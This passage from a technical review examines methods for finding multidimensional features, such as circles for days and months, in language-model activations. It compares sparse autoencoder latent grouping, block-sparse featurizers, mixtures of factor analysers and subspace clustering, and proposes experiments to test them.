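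An analyst could check this on real activations by taking features whose subspaces are already known, subtracting the overall mean from the activations, and measuring how much of the remaining squared length lies in the largest feature's subspace. A less direct test is how much variance a model with one region per activation can explain. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues report about 55% for a mixture of factor analysers and about 85% for most of their SAEs. If the unexplained 45% were noise, it would be about 0.9 times as long as the signal. Even the explained part may come from several features, since a component's mean can combine everything its activations have in common.

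Another option is to restrict the data to one context, so that most features stay constant. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts that mainly varied one quantity, such as a person's age or the temperature outside, and recorded the activation at the last token. In PCA, ages and temperatures lay along lines, days of the week on a circle, and years on a helix. This is like fixing β in the two-circle example, which leaves a circle in an affine plane.

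If the restriction works, the singular values within the context should fall sharply after the first few, and the same directions should appear in other contexts. But PCA alone is then enough to find the feature, and the analyst must already know what to vary. Pooling several contexts makes clustering relevant again, but the clusters may only correspond to the contexts. With three fixed values of β, for example, the data form three parallel copies of the same plane, so a correct clustering has three groups for one circular feature. The analyst would have to compare the groups' direction subspaces to see that they match.

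Subtracting shared components first is a less restrictive approach. For example, we can subtract from each activation the average activation for its token. This removes the token's own contribution, but also any feature that the token determines. If the token "Monday" always has the same position on the circle of days, subtracting the average removes that position. The method is therefore better suited to features that vary with context.

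After the subtraction, clusters should no longer match tokens, and one feature should account for most of what remains. The second condition is much harder to meet. If a token component accounts for 40% of the squared length and 49 equally strong features make up the rest, each feature is still only about 2% of what remains after the token component is removed.

### Recovering the active features when the subspaces are known

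If the subspaces are known, fitting the sum model is called block-sparse recovery. The matrices B₁, …, B_G, placed side by side, form one matrix B, and the coefficient vector c splits into matching blocks c₁, …, c_G. The task is to write x as Bc with as few nonzero blocks of c as possible. Dyer, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2013), in *Greedy Feature Selection for Subspace Clustering*, call self-expression "endogenous" sparse recovery because it represents each point using the data themselves. Block-sparse recovery instead uses a dictionary from outside the data.

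Minimising the number of active blocks exactly is NP-hard, and trying every set is hopeless with 10¹³⁵ of them. The usual convex substitute is

minimise ‖c₁‖₂ + … + ‖c_G‖₂ subject to x = Bc

This penalty works like the ℓ1 norm across blocks, setting many of them to zero, but does not favour sparsity within a block. A point with coordinates (3, 4) in a plane has a penalty of 5 whichever perpendicular axes we use for that plane. Its ℓ1 norm is 7 with these axes but 5 if we rotate one axis to point at it. Within an active two-dimensional feature, all points on a circle centred at the origin therefore have the same penalty.

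Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization*, describe a simple condition under which the convex problem finds the correct blocks:

(2k − 1)μ < 1

Here μ is the largest cosine of a principal angle between any two of the subspaces. For k = 50, μ must be below about 0.0101. But for any 10,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.0197, so the condition can never cover more than 25 active features in this example. If the planes are random, μ is about 0.1 and the condition covers only five.

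Eldar and Mishali give a condition that depends on many blocks at once rather than on the worst pair. Whenever c has at most 2k nonzero blocks, the squared length of Bc must differ from that of c by less than about 41%. They prove that random matrices meet such a condition with high probability if there are enough dimensions. Our example narrowly fails it, because 100 random planes in 4,096 dimensions typically produce a difference of up to about 49%. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed with 50 active features.

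The blocks can also consist of data points grouped by known labels, which subspace clustering doesn't have. In face recognition, for example, each block contains the training photographs of one person, and that block alone should be enough to represent a new photograph of that person. Elhamifar and Vidal extend the theory to such blocks, which often contain more photographs than the subspace has dimensions.

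If we know the subspaces, we can solve for each activation separately. Otherwise, we have to find both the subspaces and the activations that use them, and each depends on the other, as in subspace clustering. If we knew which activations contained a given feature, PCA on those activations could find its plane. In the example with 50 equally strong features, the plane would have about 40 times as much variance per dimension as the background, provided that the other features were spread evenly. But these groups of activations are harder to find than the clusters in subspace clustering, because there are 10,000 of them and each activation belongs to 50 instead of one.

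One could alternate between estimating the active features and updating the subspaces, as K-subspaces does for a single subspace per point, but this can also converge to a wrong answer. Methods that learn the blocks by gradient descent have a similar problem. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) trained one on synthetic data with 128 features, four of them active in each point. Some features were split between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. Every feature was captured by a single block in at least one of ten runs with different random starts, so none was impossible to recover.

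## Finding multidimensional features by grouping dictionary latents

Learning the subspaces and the activations that use them at the same time is hard, so researchers often split the work into two stages. They train an SAE, which looks only for single directions, and then group the latents whose directions seem to belong to one subspace. To see what a group J represents, they rebuild each activation x from that group alone:

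x_J = Σ_{j ∈ J} a_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of latent j, and a_j ≥ 0 is how strongly it is active in x. They skip activations where no latent in the group is active and run PCA on the rest.

Grouping latents helps mainly because the SAE has already separated features that are added together. In the earlier example of two circles that are always active together, clustering the activations finds one four-dimensional subspace. But if an SAE has learned separate latents for days and months, keeping only the day latents leaves the circle of days. Each activation can contribute to many groups instead of needing a single label. There are also far fewer latents than activations to cluster, typically tens of thousands.

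### Testing whether a group is one feature

A group of latents may combine unrelated features. Real data rarely meet the exact definition of reducibility given earlier, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points is to splitting into parts that are independent or never occur together.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the cloud's two coordinates over all rotations of the cloud. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any one line. The band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. If two features never occur together, many points lie on a line where one of them is absent, so the mixture index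 is high. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon would have a separability index of about 2 bits and a mixture index of 2/7, or 0.29, because no such band contains more than two corners. For the days of the week in GPT-2 small, the measured separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.48. The real points are less regular, partly because they vary in their distance from the centre.

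### Circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues group latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. They argue that two latents could reconstruct a circular feature only if both were active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expect the SAE to learn many latents around the circle, each similar to its neighbours, so that a chain of similar pairs connects the whole circle.

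They first tried this on synthetic points from two circles in perpendicular planes and recovered both circles almost exactly. But each point came from only one circle, so clustering the points themselves should have worked too. The test did not check the method's main advantage, which is separating features that are added together.

For GPT-2 small, they used spectral clustering to group about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

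Averaged over several pairs of principal components, the two indices ranked the three clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Combining the indices differently moved the months cluster to 105th. The indices can therefore shorten a search, but someone still has to inspect the candidates.

Engels and colleagues could not easily run spectral clustering on Mistral 7B's SAE because it had 65,536 latents. Instead, they joined each latent to its two most similar neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. Of the about 2,000 clusters they inspected, only the days and months were clearly irreducible. Tokens for "winter" fell between December and January on the circle of months. They do not know why they found so few irreducible features. There may be few to find, the clustering may have missed some, or most may need more than two dimensions.

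### Whether the models use the circles

A circle could appear in the activations without affecting what the model does. To test whether the circles have an effect, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 small got only 8 and 10 right, so the researchers did not test its circles this way.

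They used labelled prompts to find a circle in the activation at the word "Monday". They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the position on the circle was nearly enough to determine which day the model used.

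The plane from the SAE clusters worked too, although placing the days within it still relied on labels. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to labelled activations from that layer. Applied to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the same fitted plane had no effect in the intended direction. This is good evidence that grouping latents can find a subspace that the model uses, at least for days of the week.

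### K-subspaces on decoder directions

Cosine similarity can miss latents that share a subspace but point in very different directions. K-subspaces can group even perpendicular latents if other latents lie in the same plane. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) ran K-subspaces on the directions of 16,384 latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with 512 and then 768 clusters. Levinson clustered directions rather than activations because the directions show which latents write into similar subspaces, and so which may jointly encode one variable.

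Levinson looked for triangles and tetrahedra. Each corner might represent one possibility, such as first-, second- or third-person text, and a point's weights on the corners might represent the probability the model assigns to each. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 latents each, passed a screening for these shapes. Levinson also divided the latents into random clusters of the same sizes as the real ones, and three of these passed the same screening.

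The main test was whether the weights on the corners predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster. Five of the thirteen real clusters passed, for points either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random clusters did.

This is weak evidence because there were so few controls. If real and random clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would be real clusters about 29% of the time. The random clusters were also mostly larger, with 17, 47 and 51 latents, so their best single latent was chosen from more candidates and was harder to outperform. Several weights can also outperform one latent just by carrying more information, even if the cluster combines unrelated features.

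Levinson also pushed activations towards particular corners and checked whether the generated text changed to match. The most successful cluster, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.42 and was the only one that both passed the prediction test and had a positive steering score. However, one of the random clusters scored 0.36.

### Choosing a similarity measure and a threshold

Every way of grouping latents depends on choices that the data may not determine. With a cosine threshold of 0.5, six latents spaced evenly around a circle stay connected, because neighbours are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5. Five evenly spaced latents are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so none of them are connected. Engels and colleagues found that low thresholds merged the days of the week into one giant cluster and high thresholds split them up, but a range of values in between worked. K-subspaces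 needs no threshold, but the analyst must choose the number of clusters, and the method assigns every latent to one. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN can leave isolated latents ungrouped, but they still need a distance cut-off or a minimum group size.

Another approach is to group latents by when they are active. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity did not separate the three features, but the features did separate when similarity was measured by the probability that one latent is active given that another is. An Ising model also separated them. It estimates how strongly two latents promote or suppress each other after accounting for all the others. Suppression matters because latents that cover different parts of one circle may rarely be active together. The comparison used only three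 latents per feature, so it does not show how well any of these measures works on a whole dictionary.

With the Ising model, they also found a feature they had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But they call regrouping a workaround because some latents respond to several features, which blurs the statistics.

Grouping also cannot recover a feature for which the SAE has no latents. If the SAE has found the right subspace but represents positions in it coarsely, the analyst can project the original activations onto the span of the group's directions. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues found that this projection showed the continuous shape more faithfully than the sum of the latents' contributions did. The projection can also pick up other features that overlap with the subspace.

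### Why latents tile a subspace

Tiling means covering one feature with many latents, each for a small region of it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) calculates how many latents tiling can require.

If only one latent can be active at a time, reproducing a circle of radius 1 to within an error of 0.1 takes 32 latents, because every point must be within 5.7° of some latent's direction. Halving the allowed error raises the number to 63. If two latents can be active together, three latents 120° apart reproduce every point exactly.

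More generally, suppose a feature occupies d dimensions, its points have length t, and at most k latents can be active for it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if k is less than d, keeping the error within a small ε takes at least

C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. This holds if the points fill at least a small patch of directions in the subspace. The exponent comes from counting. The points within ε of the span of any k directions make up a share of the patch proportional to at most (ε/t)^(d−k). N directions give at most about N^k such spans, so N^k must be at least proportional to (t/ε)^(d−k). Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is enough.

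The bound therefore matters when an SAE has too few active latents for the features present. In the earlier example with 50 two-dimensional features active at once, an SAE limited to 64 active latents averages fewer than two per feature.

Tiling can also lower the loss when it is unnecessary, because the ℓ1 penalty for reproducing a point is lower with one latent in its exact direction than with two perpendicular latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the points are spread evenly over a sphere in the subspace and the penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss. The proof does not cover SAEs that keep only the k most active latents.

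Their synthetic test of that kind of SAE suggests that tiling depends heavily on the limit on active latents. Each activation was a sum of four features. With 64 active latents, the SAE used about 8 latents for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one, roughly one for each end of each axis. With 32 active latents, it still used about 8 for a four-dimensional feature, but it used 647 for a sixteen-dimensional one and reconstructed it poorly.

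In trained language models, the measured redundancy is milder. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the latents of published SAEs and compared each cluster's size with the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, leaving out any latents that the clustering failed to group. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that five kinds of SAE all spread known features over more latents than the features had dimensions. For example, many latents for years responded to a particular final digit, so they were active for one year in every ten.

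### Learning whole subspaces during training

Block-sparse featurizers, which researchers at the company Goodfire introduced in 2026, avoid the grouping stage by replacing each latent with a block of several directions. An encoder gives every activation coordinates in every block, and in two of the three versions that Fel and colleagues tested, only the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors stay active. The sum of the active blocks' contributions reconstructs the activation. Sparsity applies to blocks rather than individual coordinates, so an active block can use all of its coordinates. These can also be negative, which lets one block represent a whole circle.

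In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel and colleagues tested this on the synthetic sums of known features described earlier. A single block reconstructed 93–97% of its matching feature's variance on average, compared with 53% for an SAE, which was allowed to use several of its best directions against each block.

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared blocks with SAE latents that they grouped after training, using similar data. The table gives the average share of each feature's variance that the best-matching unit recovered.

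| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 36% | 36% |
| SAE, latents grouped by ValuePCA | 60% | 41% |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 65% | 59% |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 77% | 77% |

Grouping recovers much of the difference when features occur independently. When features tend to occur together, the two grouping methods can merge separate ones, because both rely on when latents are active. The test did not include grouping by direction, the method that found the circles in GPT-2.

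Two blocks can still split a feature between them, and when they do, they usually learn nearly perpendicular parts of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this splitting by making overlapping blocks compete, so that only one could be active for a given point. On the correlated data, the share of features recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

Most of the evidence from real networks concerns vision. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block covered every orientation of a curve, whereas individual neurons and SAE latents each covered a narrow range. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had sixteen available. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would need changes to suit language as well, because features in language may be hierarchical or depend on temporal order.

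Dalili and Mahdavi have nevertheless trained a similar method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, they used at most six directions from each method to predict which member of a family a token named, such as which weekday. Their blocks gave 86% accuracy and the best SAE gave 69%, although the blocks reconstructed the activations slightly less well. In Mistral 7B, one block held all twelve months in a ring in calendar order. But in GPT-2, a single six-dimensional block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so an analyst would still have to separate them.

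## Finding multidimensional features by clustering raw activations

Clustering the activations themselves would need no SAE, and could find a circle or plane whole instead of reassembling it from latents. The argument that it should work has five premises:

1. Features occupy low-dimensional subspaces.
2. Each activation lies near the subspace of one feature.
3. Every subspace contains enough activations, and they are well spread within it.
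4. The subspaces are far enough apart.
5. The computation is feasible for millions of activations.

### Low-dimensional features in mixed activations

The calendar circles are still the clearest examples of low-dimensional features. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found rings for days and months, and a curve for age. Moving an activation around a ring changed the model's calendar predictions, and moving it along the age curve made the model favour "senior" over "child". But these few examples do not show that most features are low-dimensional, and the searches through SAE latents found few others.

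*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that, across six language models, 30 principal components accounted for 40–90% of the variability in activations with about 5,000 dimensions. This shows that the data as a whole are concentrated in a few directions, but it doesn't show that each feature has its own small subspace. The analysis pooled activations from all layers, so differences between layers may account for some of the concentration. A small shared space can also make clustering harder, since at most 15 planes can be independent in 30 dimensions.

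According to *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025), earlier work has shown that token representations usually lie close to a union of low-dimensional subspaces. The paper connects this finding to the superposition hypothesis, but under that hypothesis each subspace belongs to a whole set of active features, as explained earlier.

Dalili and Mahdavi plotted the rings for days and months in Mistral 7B after centring the activations within each carrier sentence, which removes the sentence's own contribution. Without this step, each sentence could shift the ring to a different place. Someone clustering unlabelled activations does not know which ones to centre together.

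### Mixtures of factor analysers on 100 million activations

The largest test of a model that assigns each activation to one region is by Shafran and colleagues. They trained twelve mixtures of factor analysers on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per mixture. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, each with a centroid and a ten-dimensional subspace for variation around it.

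One narrow region centres on the token "National", and its directions separate uses of the word in the names of historic registers, sports leagues and committees. One broad region covers film genres, and its directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Mixtures with more components had a higher share of narrow regions. In Gemma, the larger mixtures shifted towards regions for single tokens, while in Llama most regions remained broad even with 32,000 components.

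Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each reconstruction people could interpret. They split 50 activations per method into parts and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. The average share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs.

The two figures come from different tests, though. A mixture reconstructs an activation from only two parts, the centroid and the offset from it. The centroid's description came from the region's typical contexts. For the offset, graduate students judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. An SAE has many active latents, and a language model judged whether each latent's published description fitted the context. Such descriptions usually come from a latent's strongest activations and may fit weak ones poorly. The measure also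 excludes whatever a method fails to reconstruct.

SAEs had lower reconstruction error than every mixture in two of the four layers. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but their figures show exceptions in the other two layers. In layer 18 of Gemma, the 32,000-component mixture had slightly lower error than the SAE. In layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures had much lower error, and even k-means with 1,000 clusters beat the SAE, so the SAE probably fitted the data badly.

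The mixtures reduced the error by about a quarter to a third compared with k-means with the same number of clusters, so the local subspaces capture real structure that the centroids miss.

### Changing what the model does

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the components affect the model's behavior using two benchmarks that involve swapping part of an activation for the matching part from another prompt. RAVEL tests whether the swap can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and MCQA tests whether it can change which answer position the model selects in a multiple-choice question.

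For the mixtures and SAEs, the components to swap were selected with desiderata-based masking (DBM), a supervised method. The table also shows results for DBM without either decomposition and for distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labels to learn a subspace directly.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% |
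| Gemma, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

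The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks. However, Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures with 25 to 250 components to the benchmark's own training prompts, rather than using the large mixtures described above. This gave the new mixtures an advantage over SAEs trained on general text.

Two further comparisons separate the effect of the regions from that of the subspaces. In Gemma, restricting DBM to the centroids barely changed the RAVEL scores but lowered the MCQA score from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyser, which has one subspace and no division into regions, matched the mixture on RAVEL but scored only about 35% on MCQA. The RAVEL results therefore provide no evidence that dividing the activations into regions helps. On MCQA, the model's choice of answer position seems to depend on variation within regions, which neither the centroids nor one shared subspace captures well.

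For steering, Shafran and colleagues used the large mixtures again. They moved activations part of the way towards a centroid and had a language model rate the generated text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. The median combined score was about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Simple prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both.

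These steering scores used only the centroids, so they do not test the subspaces. Moving towards a centroid also introduces everything the region's contexts share, which may be more than one feature.

### Whether a region is a feature or a context

A single theme often covers several regions. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures and compared each with its three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20% all three did. The regions for different emotions form one such neighbourhood, so if "emotion" is a single feature, the mixture has over-segmented it.

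*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) explains why smaller regions do not solve this. Suppose activations at colour words contain a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence and a still weaker one for the word's grammatical role. Large regions would separate the colours. Smaller regions would also separate red in French sentences from red in English sentences, and still smaller ones would divide each of those by grammatical role. With ten colours, two languages and three roles, there would be 60 regions, and none would represent language alone.

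Rumbelow's own method divides activations into regions without fitting subspaces. It subtracts a common centre from each activation, rescales the result to unit length and compares it with stored activations called exemplars. If the nearest exemplar is close enough, the activation joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise, the activation becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a full batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars.

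The regions detect concepts well on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. The best set scored 0.937 in Gemma-2-2B-it, where the score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it. The best SAE method scored 0.911, and two methods that fitted a direction to labelled examples scored 0.946. But a classifier based only on which words appeared in the text scored 0.931, so regions that follow tokens and topics can do well on this benchmark without isolating the model's features.

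Other results suggest that regions and SAE latents capture different things. About a fifth of the regions in the set of 203, and about a tenth in the set of 20,295, closely matched one of the SAE's latents, judged by the tokens on which each scored highest. Editing with the smaller set also worked poorly, scoring only 0.05–0.06 out of 1 for changing the intended attribute on a version of RAVEL.

Plain k-means produces a similar pattern. In an informal experiment on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recursive k-means divided a million activations into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. Several of the smallest clusters contained the word "in", with separate clusters for "in" after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. Replacing the last token's activation with one pointing towards a cluster's centre made the model continue as if the prompt had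 ended with that cluster's typical token.

A language model could pick out a real cluster's examples from a random mixture about 97% of the time, but an SAE latent's examples only 79% of the time. The comparison is biased towards the clusters, because the 20 examples shown came from about 161,000 candidates per cluster at the coarsest level but only about 39 per latent. The latents' examples therefore included many weak activations.

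Clustering can also explain much of the variance without finding features. On Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, k-means with about 4,000 to 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance, while SAEs often explained more than 90%. For Gaussian data spread evenly over 512 dimensions, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 4%, so the activations are far from evenly spread. But a few directions with very high variance could produce the k-means result even if the data had no separate clusters.

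### Coverage, separation and cost

Even a common feature can leave large gaps in its subspace. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the points and their opposites lie about 26° apart. In the earlier example, a 20° gap almost disconnected two bunches of points in a plane. Sparse subspace clustering might therefore return seven clusters, one for each day, instead of one for the whole circle.

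Rare features have too few activations to define a group reliably. When Rumbelow rebuilt the regions with the activations in a different order, the most stable regions were those with many members pointing in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between matched regions was about 0.8 for the fifth predicted to be most reliable, based on size and coherence, and 0.6 for the fifth predicted to be least reliable. Shafran and colleagues warn that a mixture model may assign an activation from a rare region to a component that fits it poorly.

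There is less evidence on how far apart the subspaces are. Dalili and Mahdavi's model assumes that different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. The shared calendar block in GPT-2 suggests that related features may be much closer. The comparison of neighbouring regions in the mixtures doesn't resolve this, because it used distances between centroids rather than principal angles between subspaces.

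Activations also share a large offset from the origin, so almost any two of them point in similar directions. Subtracting a common centre, as Rumbelow does, removes this offset but not the components that only some activations share.

Compute is no longer the main obstacle. Rumbelow's method needs about a thousandth as many tokens as comparable SAEs, and the earlier estimates suggest that sparse self-expression with exemplars is feasible for 100 million activations.

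The premise that each activation lies near one feature's subspace is therefore the weakest of the five, and better coverage or faster computation would not make it true.

### Dividing the space instead of the activations

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) avoids this premise by dividing the activation space into orthogonal subspaces. Each activation then has a component in every subspace, so it does not need a single label.

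Neighbour distance minimisation rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it measures the distance from each activation's part to the nearest part of another activation. Training adjusts the rotation to minimise these distances.

The earlier example of two circles that are always active together shows why this can work. Each point has the form (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β). The correct division puts the first two coordinates in one block and the last two in the other, so the points in each block lie on a circle. A wrong division might pair cos α with cos β, and if the angles are independent, those points fill a square. With 1,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.003 for the correct division and 0.03 for the wrong one.

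Huang and Hahn tested the method on a small network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. At most one feature from each group was active at a time, and the method recovered the two groups' subspaces almost perfectly. To choose the block sizes, the method starts with small blocks and merges pairs that still have high mutual information.

In GPT-2 small, they used five pieces of information, such as the previous token, whose role in the model earlier research had identified. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a prompt in which that information was different, then measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. The score is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if a single block accounts for almost all of the effect.

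| Method | Effect alone | Adjusted for block size | Adjusted for block variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Grouped SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Before adjustment, the new method and grouped latents score practically the same, so nearly all of the new method's lead comes from the adjustment. The comparison also gave every alternative the block sizes that the new method found, and it reported the new method's results at the settings that did best on these tests. This is encouraging evidence for dividing the space, but only weak evidence that doing so works better than grouping latents.

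The blocks often had consistent meanings. In one layer, separate blocks represented the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted a fact it had learned, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional block affected the model's use of its stored knowledge, while a 64-dimensional block affected its use of the statement in the prompt.

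These blocks are much larger than the plane of a circular feature. The search started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so a 4,096-dimensional space could have at most 128 of them. The method also requires the blocks to be perpendicular, which may not suit features that overlap.

Subspace clustering might still be useful within a block. Huang and Hahn expect a block to represent mutually exclusive alternatives, such as possible previous tokens. If only one is active at a time, the assumption of one subspace per point is much more reasonable for a block than for the whole activation.

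### Sparse self-expression remains untested

No published work appears to test sparse subspace clustering on language-model activations. Inference-time decomposition, described earlier, comes close because it represents activations using other activations, but it does not build a similarity graph or cluster the activations.

Two other papers use related ideas. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains small SAEs with 5 to 50 latents on sentence activations and describes this as "effectively" subspace clustering. But several latents can be active in one sentence, so the method still represents activations as sums of latоnt directions. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) does use self-expression, but applies it to the gradients of observed variables with respect to a model's latent variables.

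The results from mixtures and k-means therefore do not show how well sparse self-expression would work. Unlike those methods, it could join distant parts of one feature, but the earlier objection about sums of features still applies.

### A test of both routes

A fair test would run subspace clustering and SAE grouping on the same activations, with some features known in advance. The researcher could start by planting a feature in real activations. They would choose a random plane, pick points on a circle in that plane at angles unrelated to the text, and add a point to one in every thousand activations. Both methods would then search for the plane without information about its location or which activations changed.

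Varying the circle's radius would test the assumption that each activation contains one feature. The earlier figures suggest that, if the other features behave like random noise, sparse subspace clustering should find the plane when the circle accounts for more than about 90% of an activation's squared length. They also suggest it should fail at about 2%. The experiment would show where between these limits each method stops working. Adding a second circle to some of the same activations would show whether a method can separate features that occur together.

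Planted circles test whether a method can recover known features, but no model has learned to use them. Levinson uses a more natural test, a small transformer trained on text from five independent random processes, with each token containing information about all five. Grouping SAE latents recovered all five components without labels, explaining 61% of the variance on average. Clustering the same transformer's raw activations would allow a direct comparison of the two methods.

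The next test should use the circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months. The researcher can compute a reference plane from labelled prompts and use it only for scoring. They could also run the same intervention test on a plane from subspace clustering as on the plane from SAE clusters. The months are also a good test of over-segmentation, since Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 SAE latents that respond to month names.

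A larger dictionary has more chances of a good match, so both methods should use the same training activations, computing time and number of stored vectors. A mixture with 32,000 components of rank 10 stores 352,000 vectors, counting the centroids, whereas the SAE that Shafran and colleagues used for Gemma had about 65,000 latents. The comparison should also use the same number of candidate subspaces from each method, ranked without labels. Tests on random groups of the same sizes, and on activations with no planted feature, would show how often each method produces a convincing match by chance.

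The pattern of failures would help identify the cause. If sparse subspace clustering found strong planted circles but missed weak ones and the calendar circles, the other features in each activation would probably be the cause. If it put each day in a separate cluster, the gaps between points would be a better explanation. If it recovered the calendar planes as well as SAE grouping did on the same budget, researchers could find at least these features without training an SAE.
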